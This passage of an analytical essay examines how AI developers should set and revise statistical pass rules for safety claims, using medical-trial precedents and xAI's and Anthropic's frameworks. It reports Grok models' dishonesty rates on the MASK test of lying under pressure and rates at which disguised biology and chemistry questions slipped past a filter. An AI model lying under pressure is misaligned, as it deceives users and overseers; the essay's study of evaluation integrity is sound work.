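| 0.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| 1.0 (no effect) | 9.9% | 6.8% |

With the larger trial, a result can also be inconclusive, because an estimate can be significant and still miss 0.70. This happens at most 8.3% of the time in the scenarios that Roychoudhury and colleagues calculated.

Some reviewers of such trials have complained that the 50% chance shows the study is too small. Roychoudhury and colleagues reply that 50% is the right figure at the decision value, because a higher or lower chance would bias the decision towards go or no-go. They advise planners to explain this in the trial's protocol and to report the power for effects considerably better than the decision value. Likewise, an AI safeguard built to achieve exactly the required reduction will fail about half the time, however many prompts the developer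 runs, so it has to exceed the requirement to pass reliably.

### A worked test of a chatbot

In an invented example, model A gives harmful answers in 10% of test cases, and model B is supposed to replace it. The decision value is a 50% relative reduction, so B's rate should be 5% or less. The limit on false alarms is 2.5%.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance is the rate multiplied by one minus the rate. That is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for model A and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for model B, which add up to 0.1375. The distance between no improvement and the decision value is 5 percentage points, or 0.05. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.1375 ÷ 0.05² = 211.3, so the developer needs 212 cases for each model.

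A test of that size would produce about 21 harmful answers from model A and 11 from model B. The estimated reduction would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true reductions reasonably compatible with the data) of about zero to 75%. The result would be good evidence that B is somewhat safer but weak evidence that it is much safer.

A stricter rule would also require the lower limit of this confidence interval to be above a 30% reduction. The calculation now uses the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.5 for a 50% reduction and 0.7 for a 30% reduction. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.336 apart. With *n* cases per model, the variance of the logarithm of the ratio is (0.90 ÷ 0.10 + 0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ *n*, or 28 ÷ *n*. The developer therefore needs 1.96² × 28 ÷ 0.336², or about 950 cases per model.

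| Reduction that the lower limit must exceed | Cases per model for an observed 50% reduction to pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 212 |
| 20% | About 490 |
| 30% | About 950 |
| 40% | About 3,240 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Calculating with ratios would give 224 cases in the top row instead of 212. With 212 cases, the same data could pass by one method and fail by the other, so the rule has to specify which method to use.

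Bishara's *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* shows the same steep rise for medical trials. In one example, a trial needs 16 patients per group to show that a treatment has some effect, 63 to show that the effect is more than half of what the planners expect, and 1,568 to show that it is more than nine-tenths.

Requiring the lower limit to reach 50% takes far more cases than requiring only the estimate to reach it. If model B's true reduction is 60%, the developer needs about 450 cases per model for an 80% chance of passing under the estimate rule, and about 5,200 under the lower-limit rule. However, the estimate rule also passes some models whose true reduction is below 50%. A model with a true reduction of 40% passes about 21% of the time with 500 cases per model, and about 6% of the time with 2,000.

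An AI company can easily run 5,200 prompts, so it has less justification than a hospital for using a lax rule to save costs. But rare harms require many more cases. If model A gives 10 harmful answers in 10,000, even the rule with a 30% lower limit requires about 102,000 cases per model, which is too many for clinicians to grade by hand.

### Related cases and mistaken graders

These figures assume that each test case provides independent evidence. Developers often write one scenario and produce many versions of it, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of versions per scenario and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten versions of each scenario and an *r* of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so the developer needs about 3,500 prompts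 instead of 950. The developer would do better to write more scenarios than to write more versions of each one.

The developer can also use fewer prompts by giving both models the same ones and comparing their answers prompt by prompt, which removes the variation due to prompt difficulty. Suppose model B corrects half of model A's harmful answers and adds none of its own. In 120 prompts it would correct about six. If B were no safer than A, the chance that all six changes favoured B would be 1 in 64, which is below 2.5%. So about 120 shared prompts could replace 212 separate ones for each model.

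Testing more cases does not correct grading errors. If the grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the measured rates are 13.5% for model A and 9.25% for model B. The measured reduction is then 31%, although the true reduction is 50%, and a larger test only makes model B more likely to fail.

A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct each measured rate by subtracting the rate of wrong flags, 5%, and dividing by 0.85, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. That gives 10% and 5% again. But the error rates are estimates, so the confidence interval should include their uncertainty. They are also hard to estimate when qualified people disagree about what counts as harmful, as OpenAI's clinicians did in about a quarter of cases. The developer could calculate the result once with the stricter clinician's grades and once with the more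 lenient one's, and require the model to pass both times.

### The rule for COVID-19 vaccines

In June 2020 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, used a rule of this kind when it told vaccine makers that a COVID-19 vaccine should have an estimated efficacy of at least 50% against placebo, with a lower confidence limit above 30%. Vaccine efficacy is the relative reduction in the rate of disease, so a rule of the same form could test a claim that a filter halves harmful answers. The evidence had to rule out any reduction of 30% or less, which is a higher standard than ruling out no reduction.

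The FDA's Doran Fink explained in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) why a weak vaccine could do more harm than good. People who wrongly thought they were protected might take fewer precautions. A weak vaccine could also interfere with testing better ones. If it became the standard that later vaccines only had to roughly match, quality could slip a little each time. The more vaccines companies tested, the more likely a poor one was to pass by chance.

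Each of these reasons has a counterpart in AI. A hospital might supervise a chatbot less closely because it has a new filter, and a weak filter may become the baseline for the next one. A developer can also try many versions. If it tests 20 useless filters, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than no filter, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

These arguments support a high standard but do not show that it should be 50%. *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials* (Mezher, 2020) reports how Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, defended the 50% figure. "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No," he said. Marks explained that with a much lower figure, the lower limit could fall so far that a vaccine might do very little. If the FDA had required 70% or 80%, there might have been no vaccine until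 most people had already caught the virus.

So the number was a compromise between approving a weak vaccine and approving one late. Heidt's *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that experts disagreed about whether it was too low or too demanding. The FDA published the figure before the large trials reported, although it did not claim that the figure came from a survey of the people who would get the vaccine.

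Krause, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 vaccine trials should seek worthwhile efficacy*, supported the same two figures, which the World Health Organization also recommended. In their example, a vaccine just meets both requirements with 50 cases of disease among vaccinated people and 100 among an equal number given placebo. The trial they were planning would also check the results earlier, when a vaccine would need a better estimate to pass. It could pass with 10 cases against 40, a 75% reduction, or with 30 against 70, a 57% reduction. The requirement for the lower limit is harder to meet than the one for the estimate when there is little data, but easier when there is a lot.

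Their example also shows that a small difference in the lower limit can change whether a claim passes. Krause and colleagues report that the interval for 50 cases against 100 just excludes 30%, but the common approximation for the logarithm of a ratio puts the lower limit at 29.8%, which would fail. According to *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, different methods can give different lower limits and so change the conclusion.

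Regulators chose different limits. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*, which reports the Oxford vaccine trials, says some authorities wanted a lower limit above 20% and others above 30%. In revised guidance from October 2023, the FDA dropped both of its figures and asked vaccine makers to justify their own.

### Does the second criterion do more harm than good?

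Senn thinks that people who demand "relevant significance" often don't realize what they are asking for. They add a requirement to a trial that was planned to be just large enough for significance. Requiring the estimate to reach the target difference cuts the power from 80% to 50%, and requiring the confidence interval to exclude anything smaller than the target cuts it to 2.5%.

Senn worries about dropping good drugs because a company that drops a drug will probably never study it again, whereas one that continues will collect more data and can change its mind. This argument is weaker for AI safeguards, because a developer whose filter fails the test can improve it and retest it within weeks, while a filter that passes by mistake may affect millions of users at once. The argument is stronger when model B would replace a more harmful model A.

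Defenders of the dual criterion can accept Senn's arithmetic and still keep the rule. If planners set the decision value first, they can make the trial large enough to give clearly better drugs a good chance of passing, though a larger trial may cost more.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo adds, in the discussion of Senn's article, that anyone who wants good evidence for an effect of a particular size has to look at the lower confidence limit, not the estimate. A developer should therefore publish that limit even if its pass rule uses only the estimate.

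Vach and Gladstone (2013), in *A framework to assess the impact of applying formal criteria*, found that in a trial with 90% power, the risk of accepting a treatment with an irrelevant effect is often rather small even without a second criterion. Adding one reduces that risk but makes it more likely that a treatment with a relevant effect will fail. After weighting the two errors, they concluded that such criteria often do more harm than good. This conclusion depends on the weights, which their conference abstract does not state.

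Vach and Gladstone's result also depends on the size of the trial. In a trial with 90% power, an estimate has to reach about 60% of the effect that the planners assumed before it is statistically significant, so significance already excludes most trivial effects. In a test with a million prompts, even a trivial effect can be significant. The result is therefore a good reason to be careful about adding a decision value to a small trial, but it gives little reason to leave one out of a large AI test.

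They also found that in large samples it makes no difference whether the criterion applies to the estimate or to the lower limit. For a test of known size, a requirement for one can be restated as a requirement for the other. In the 950-case test, requiring a lower limit above 30% is the same as requiring an estimate of about 50% or more.

### Choosing how often to be wrong

The 2.5% limit on false alarms is a convention, and researchers can also ask the people who bear the consequences what it should be. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit from a survey in which heart-failure patients chose between imaginary devices that differed in how many extra years of life they offered and in the risk of complications or death.

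From these choices the researchers estimated how much patients lose when a regulator approves a useless device and when it rejects a good one. They multiplied each loss by its probability and found the limit that minimized the total. For a hypothetical trial with 600 patients per group, the best limit was 3.2%, which gave a power of 83.2%, compared with about 80% at the usual limit of 2.5%. For riskier devices, or for patients who are more afraid of risk, the best limit could be below 2.5%.

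Device makers, who benefit from a laxer limit, helped pay for the study and employed several of its authors. But the researchers published a spreadsheet that lets critics enter their own figures, so critics who disagree with the limit can show which figures they dispute.

An AI developer could put similar choices to its respondents, though changing the limit has a modest effect on the size of the test. In the chatbot example, raising the limit from 2.5% to 3.2% lowers the minimum from 212 cases per model to 189, while tightening it to 0.1% raises the minimum to 526. Running a few hundred more cases per model is a small burden when a wrongly approved safeguard could lead to deaths.

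### What AI companies report

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies published some of the figures a pass rule needs, but they did not publish the rule itself. For example, Anthropic published margins of error for its bioweapons-planning trial, and OpenAI published a significance test for its self-harm results.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate an interval themselves. In OpenAI's automated self-harm test of October 2025, non-compliant answers fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction. With 1,000 unrelated conversations per model, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 69%, so the update would pass even a rule that required the lower limit to reach 50%. If the conversations were as closely related as those in the example above, with a multiplier of 3.7, the interval would run from 39% to 75% and the update would fail. A company that wants readers to trust its percentage should therefore say how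 many distinct scenarios it tested.

### Who decides when the result is inconclusive

A vaccine from the German company CureVac came close to the 50% line. CureVac (2021) announced that its main trial had met its statistical criteria for success, based on 228 cases, but the estimated efficacy was 48%. The company highlighted better results in parts of the data, including 53% among people aged 18 to 60. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* gives an efficacy of 70.7% against moderate to severe disease across the whole trial.

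These figures deserved attention, but a company that searches enough subgroups will usually find one above the threshold. Fox News quoted Marco Cavaleri of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as saying regulators would look at all the evidence even if a vaccine missed 50%. According to the EMA, CureVac withdrew its application before the agency decided, while questions remained about the vaccine's quality and its modest efficacy.

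When no outside body is responsible for deciding whether a result passes, the people who ran the test tend to decide. Bishara audited 30 recent trials and found four whose sample size was based on the smallest acceptable difference. Two of these had a statistically significant result that fell short of that difference. In one, the confidence interval excluded the difference, but the researchers called the result clinically significant because more than half of the treated patients had improved by more than the minimum. That may be a fair argument, but they should have decided before seeing the data whether to use the average or the share of patients who improved.

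An AI developer should name a different decision-maker for each kind of inconclusive result. If the evidence is strong but the reduction is only 46%, more testing will not help. Someone has to judge whether the other benefits make up for the shortfall, and that should be the people who set the requirement or an independent body acting for them, not the team that built the model.

If the estimate is large enough but the evidence is weak, the testing staff can collect more data, up to a maximum fixed in advance. They should not keep checking until the model passes. Someone who tests a useless filter in five equal batches, and applies the 2.5% limit to the running total after each batch, has about a 7% chance of getting a significant result at some point. To deal with this problem, Krause and colleagues planned a vaccine trial with a stricter standard at the early checks.

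For the invented chatbot, the complete rule might read as follows.

> We will test each model on 2,000 conversations, each from a different scenario. Model B passes if the estimated reduction in harmful answers is at least 50% and the lower 95% confidence limit, calculated from the ratio of the two rates, is above 30%. It fails if it meets neither condition. If it meets only the condition on the lower limit, the independent panel that set the 50% requirement will decide within 30 days and publish its reasons. If it meets only the condition on the estimate, we will test each model once more, on 2,000 new conversations, and apply the rule to all the data with a 99% confidence interval. If the result is still inconclusive, model B fails. We will publish the result whatever it is.

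If model A's measured rate is 10%, an estimated reduction between about 44% and 50% would go to the panel. The second inconclusive result could arise only if harmful answers were much rarer than expected, because 2,000 cases is about twice the number the rule requires at a baseline of 10%.

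## Revise the value after results are known

Suppose model B cuts harmful answers by 42% in its test, but the rule required 50%. The developer had told the panel that B would refuse 60 more legitimate requests in every 10,000, and learns after the test that B refuses only 48 more. Had the panel known the lower figure, it might have required only a 40% cut.

The developer could correct the requirement for future tests and let B's failure stand. It could reinterpret the finished test by comparing the 42% with the new figure and announcing a pass. Or, if it saw the failure coming, it could lower or drop the requirement so that B would not fail.

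Applying a revised requirement only to future tests leaves the evidence as strong as it was. Suppose 40% is the better requirement, and B's true reduction is only 30%. With 500 cases per model and a baseline of 10%, B's estimated reduction would reach 40% by luck about 23% of the time. But a developer that found reasons for 40% after a result of 42% might also have found reasons for 30% after a result of 32%. B would then have had about a 50% chance of passing. Readers see only the argument for 40%, and however good it is, they cannot tell whether the developer would have argued for 30% after a lower result.

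A developer whose product passes also has little reason to ask whether 50% was too lenient, so developers will mostly look for mistakes in the requirement when their products fail. Anthropic's follow-up of its staff survey was one-sided in the same way, because the company rechecked only the unwelcome answers.

### Trials that never return to their planned difference

Medical researchers often avoid the problem by not mentioning the planned figure again. *Rehabilitation interventions in randomized controlled trials for low back pain* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2019) examined 42 trials of treatments such as exercise and manipulation. Each trial's planners had stated a minimal important difference when they calculated how many patients they needed, and the reviewers compared the results with that figure.

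| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant, and reached the planned difference | 15 |
| Statistically significant, but fell short of it | 10 |
| Not significant, but reached it | 1 |
| Neither | 16 |

Ten of the 25 significant results were smaller than the difference the researchers had called important. This alone does not show that anything went wrong, because the planners used that figure as a target difference, and a treatment whose true effect equals the target will show a smaller effect in about half of trials.

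The reporting of these results is more worrying. Sixteen of the 26 reports on trials that fell short of the planned difference did not discuss whether the result was clinically relevant, compared with 2 of the 16 on trials that reached it.

Eleven of the 16 did not discuss the clinical relevance of the main outcome. Four discussed only how much patients had improved since the start of the trial, which is an easier test because back pain often gets better without treatment. One discussed relevance at a follow-up date that the original calculation had not used. In these last five cases, the researchers replaced their planned comparison with another.

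Gianola and colleagues studied only non-drug trials that were published between 1996 and 2014 and stated a planned difference. But their result suggests that even when researchers write a figure down in advance, someone has to make them report whether they reached it. Only 20 of the 42 trials cited a source for the figure, and researchers probably find it easier to ignore a number that nobody has justified.

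*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* insists on fixing the important difference beforehand, but leaves it out when judging an example result. The guide calls a result "positive" only if the whole confidence interval is better than the important difference. It then calls the result of an imaginary trial, with an interval from a 9% to a 26% reduction, "positive" without stating the important difference. That verdict is correct only if a reduction of 9% or less is important. With an important difference of 20%, the guide's own example, the result would be "imprecise".

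### The dispute over lecanemab

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab shows what happens when nobody agrees, before the result is known, on how large a difference would be important. Its main trial followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months. The researchers scored memory, judgement and daily life on a scale from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. On average, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points and those on placebo by 1.66 (van Dyck et al., 2023).

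The difference was 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67), which was statistically significant and exceeded the trial's target difference of 0.373 points. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

Critics compared the 0.45 with a figure from outside the trial. In 2019, Andrews and colleagues had studied patients whom clinicians judged to have declined meaningfully since an earlier visit. On average, scores had worsened by about 1 point in those with mild cognitive impairment and about 1.6 points in those with mild Alzheimer's disease. By that standard, lecanemab's effect is less than half of a meaningful decline, and even the top of the confidence interval is smaller than one.

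Andrews and colleagues had published this standard more than three years before the result, so the critics had not invented it to defeat lecanemab. In 2021, Liu, Schneider and Howard had also called for Alzheimer's trials to show effects of a minimum important size. But the trial had not adopted the figure, so its supporters could fairly say that critics were applying a test the researchers had never agreed to.

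Supporters also had a substantive objection. Petersen and colleagues argued in 2023 that a threshold for change within one patient does not apply to an average difference between two groups. The placebo group worsened by only 1.66 points in 18 months, so a drug would have to slow decline by about 60% to make a difference of 1 point, and stop it almost completely to make a difference of 1.6 points. Few people would call a drug worthless because it did less than that.

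This objection shows that the critics' figure is too strict for an 18-month trial, but not that 0.45 points is enough. A difference that patients and carers cannot notice is still unnoticeable when the disease progresses slowly. Supporters replied that a delay might add up over the years, but an 18-month trial could not confirm this.

Both sides could also choose how to describe the result. The difference of 0.45 points is 2.5% of the scale, or a 27% slower decline. If each group declined at a steady rate, patients on lecanemab had declined as much by 18 months as those on placebo had about five months earlier, and they would take nearly seven months longer to decline by the full 1.66 points. People who heard different descriptions would probably disagree about whether the drug is worthwhile.

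More data would not have settled this dispute quickly, because the two sides already agreed on the size of the effect. The survey of the Japanese public described earlier asked a better question, which was how much benefit people wanted. The median respondent wanted roughly twice what lecanemab offers. But the researchers ran the survey after the trial, so supporters could suspect them of choosing the question with the answer in mind.

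The FDA gave the drug full approval in July 2023, but a year later the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusal because it judged that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for a narrower group, excluding patients with two copies of a gene variant that makes these side effects more likely. It could defend this reversal without declaring a smaller benefit acceptable, because the drug's risks were lower in the remaining patients. Similarly, an AI developer whose product fails could remove the riskiest uses and make a narrower claim, but it would need to test that claim on new cases.

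### How trials change their rules midway

Researchers may change a trial's rules before they know the results. ICH E9, the main international guideline on trial statistics, tells them to finalise the analysis plan before they learn which patients received which treatment. They may look at pooled data, for instance to see how much patients' scores vary, because these data do not show which treatment is doing better.

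The American trial of remdesivir for COVID-19 shows how this can work. The researchers first planned to compare patients' condition on the fifteenth day. In March 2020, when they had enrolled 72 patients, it was becoming clear that the illness could last longer than expected, so a comparison on a single day might miss the drug's benefit. The trial's statisticians proposed measuring time to recovery instead. The statisticians did not know who was receiving the drug and had no outcome data, according to the final report by Beigel and colleagues. The researchers kept the original measure as a secondary one and reported both. Remdesivir did significantly better than placebo on each.

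The remdesivir trial's planners changed the outcome, not the size of benefit they required, but publishing both results would work for either change. It meant that readers did not have to trust that the change was innocent. If remdesivir had succeeded only on the new outcome, readers would have seen that the conclusion depended on the change.

The rules for margins are stricter. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. A company whose drug fails to beat its rival may want to claim afterwards that the drug is not much worse. European guidance from 2000 accepts this if the company set the margin in advance. It warns that a margin will be difficult to justify afterwards, and that doing so will probably work only in rare cases where a value is already widely accepted. An AI developer that lowers its required reduction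 in harm after failing to meet it is in much the same position as the drug company.

Regulators also revise requirements for future cases. When the FDA dropped its figures for COVID-19 vaccines, it was giving vaccine makers new advice, and the change did not mean that CureVac's vaccine had passed after all.

### xAI's two limits

AI companies have also changed limits they published in their own safety policies. None of the limits in the examples below came from asking people how large a reduction in harm they required.

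xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared on 20 August 2025. In it xAI, which makes the Grok models, set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a model something in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask the same thing neutrally and compare the answers.

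Both conditions set a maximum test score, not a required improvement over a baseline. The framework names outside experts who helped write the restricted questions, but gives no reason for choosing 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. Still, the limits were public, numerical and dated, so outsiders could compare them with later results.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
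| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% | A modified version of MASK |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK with new grading |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK with new grading |

xAI first breached the limit within a week. *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model that xAI released anyway. The card does not mention the limit. According to the card, xAI did not consider the score a serious concern because the model is for writing code and the company did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant.

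That reason might have justified a separate limit for coding models if xAI had set one beforehand, but its framework made no exception for them. The argument is also weak because a model can harm a programmer by falsely reporting that it has fixed a bug. xAI later built a test for this and reported the results in the card for Grok 4.5.

The next general model also exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for the company's cloud customers, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The limit applied to "system deployment", and the framework did not explain how to judge a system that passed in one mode and failed in the other.

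xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 49% with reasoning, just under the limit. MASK has 1,000 questions, so if they are a fair sample of such situations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%. A pass rule that required the whole interval to be below 50% would have made the result inconclusive. xAI's rule did not say how strong the evidence had to be.

The limit on restricted questions was also unclear, because the framework did not say whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied to questions disguised with instructions meant to fool the filter that blocks them. In the same card, the filter missed 3% of undisguised biology questions and no undisguised chemistry questions. When testers disguised the questions, it missed 20% of those about biology and 12% of those about chemistry. The model may have refused some questions that the filter let through, so these are not answer rates.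 A company can settle this kind of ambiguity in its own favour once it has the results.

xAI did handle one correction well. It had discovered that its earlier refusal tests used only the English prompts, although it had described them as multilingual. It disclosed the mistake, ran the full test on Grok 4.1 and warned readers not to compare the new figures with the old ones.

In December 2025 xAI replaced its policy with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Both numbers stayed the same, even though at least two releases had exceeded the limit on dishonesty. The framework says that for some releases the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That is sometimes true, but the framework does not require xAI to announce when it relies on this exception.

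The test then changed before the limit did. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modification. It also lists 43% for Grok 4, the same figure that xAI had published for the original test. Unless xAI retested Grok 4 on the modified version and got the same score, the two figures come from different tests.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July under the company's new trading name, reports that graders also stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable. For example, one MASK question asks the model, acting as a zoo's marketing assistant, whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes may be deceiving a customer or playing a part.

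However, the rate fell from 27% to 0.67% while both the model and the grading changed, so nobody outside xAI can tell how much more honest the new model is. xAI could have shown this by grading Grok 4.5 with both the old and new methods. The correction also does not justify the earlier releases. If excluding role-play lowered Grok Code Fast 1's rate of 71.9% by 30 points, the model would score about 42%, which is under the limit, but xAI did not know that when it released the model.

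By July xAI had removed the limits. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains no numerical limit and refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later the Grok 4.5 card described the dishonesty score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

There is no sign that the company dropped the numbers so that Grok 4.5 would pass. With all its safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, so it would have met the old limit of 1 in 20 if the questions were similar. The 50% limit on dishonesty had also become useless for models that score around 1% under the new grading.

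But that was a reason to lower the limit, perhaps to 5%, rather than remove it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the dishonesty rate nearly tripled, from 0.67% to 1.90%. The rate is still low, but no published rule defines what increase would matter. The card also describes the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry as below the framework's "safety thresholds" and cites the June document, which gives no figures for those thresholds.

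Other companies' policies have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies, including xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority to make decisions.

### From thresholds to arguments at Anthropic

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had required safeguards for models that reached certain levels of ability. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back, whatever its competitors did. These levels were capability thresholds, and no panel of users or outside experts had set them as required reductions in harm.

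The company had already changed the policy at awkward times. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of protection, it narrowed the range of insiders that level had to protect the model against. Defending against every skilled employee may well have been unrealistic, but a company that discovers this just before it has to meet the standard will struggle to convince outsiders that the deadline did not influence its decision.

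Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the general commitment to hold back even if other developers do not. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its planned safety work and regular risk reports in which it argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. It separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place without help from governments. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe.

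The first reason fits what happened with Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, when Anthropic had to fall back on its staff survey. By April, Anthropic had changed the threshold in its policy from replacing an entry-level researcher to replacing all the company's researchers. The new threshold may be closer to the real danger, but a model is much less likely to reach it, and Anthropic adopted it just as it became hard to show clearly that its models were below the old one.

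The argument about competitors is stronger than it may look because it concerns what a pause would achieve, not how dangerous a model is. If a pause by one company doesn't reduce total harm, a rule requiring that pause is hard to defend. But Anthropic could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment that lapses when rivals move ahead gives people little assurance when they most need it.

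Critics objected mainly to the loss of a fixed threshold. Chris Painter of METR warned that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to reverse part of version 3.0, although it praised the company's framework for its detail and commitments to outside audits.

An argued case can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, and outsiders can criticize its reasoning, as METR did when it found Anthropic's original evidence insufficient. But the company decides what follows from that criticism, whereas a pass rule has a stated consequence for insufficient evidence, such as more testing or no release.

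A developer could combine the two by fixing a decision value and publishing an argument whenever it wants to depart from that value. Readers would then know that the product had fallen short of the value, and could judge the developer's reasons for releasing it anyway.

### A procedure for changing the figure

A developer should be able to correct a bad requirement, but not use the correction to pass a product that has already failed. The table sets out a procedure for this. Each step has some precedent, but no developer appears to have applied the whole procedure to a required reduction in harm.

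| Step | Precedent | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original figure public, with its date and reasons | Trial protocols; xAI's dated frameworks | Doing this for a figure that respondents set |
| Name in advance the events that reopen the question | xAI's 2026 framework lists events that may prompt new tests of a model | Events that reopen the requirement itself |
| Ask the same people again before they see the result | The stomach-cancer trial | Any use by an AI developer |
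| Publish the verdict under the old rule and the new one | The remdesivir trial | Doing this for a safety claim |
| Never turn a finished failure into a pass | European guidance makes it difficult for margins | A complete ban |

Suitable triggers include a serious incident, a fault in the grading, or a change of more than 25% in the number of wrongful refusals or in the baseline rate of harm. A yearly review would catch slower changes. A failed test should not be a trigger, but if it leads someone to discover a real mistake, the developer can correct that mistake for later tests.

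A developer that collected exchange rates can recalculate the requirement without a new survey. It must publish the formula and the measurement it will use before the test, because otherwise it could recalculate only when doing so helps its case.

When the developer needs new answers, it should ask the original respondents, so that any change is not due to asking different people. The stomach-cancer researchers did this before their results were out, but AI results often become public within days, so a developer will sometimes be too late to ask before respondents hear the result. It could then also question new people who have not heard the result, and publish the two groups' answers separately.

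The questions put to the panel should include the corrected facts but not the product's result. In the example at the start of this section, the panel would learn that B adds 48 refusals instead of 60, but not that it scored 42%. If the panel then chose 40%, the developer would report that B failed the 50% requirement in force when it was tested, and that its estimate was above the new requirement. B would still have to pass a new test.

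A new test is worthwhile because the 42% may have been partly luck, and passing B retroactively would mean approving it even if its true reduction were below 40%. With 5,000 new conversations per model and a baseline of 10%, B would have about a 68% chance of showing a reduction of at least 40% if its true reduction is 42%, and about a 12% chance if its true reduction is 35%.

The ban should not stop the panel from raising its requirement after a model has passed. If the panel does so, the developer should publish that the model now falls short and set a date by which it must improve. If people are being seriously hurt, the developer should restrict the model at once, without waiting for the panel to agree on a new requirement.
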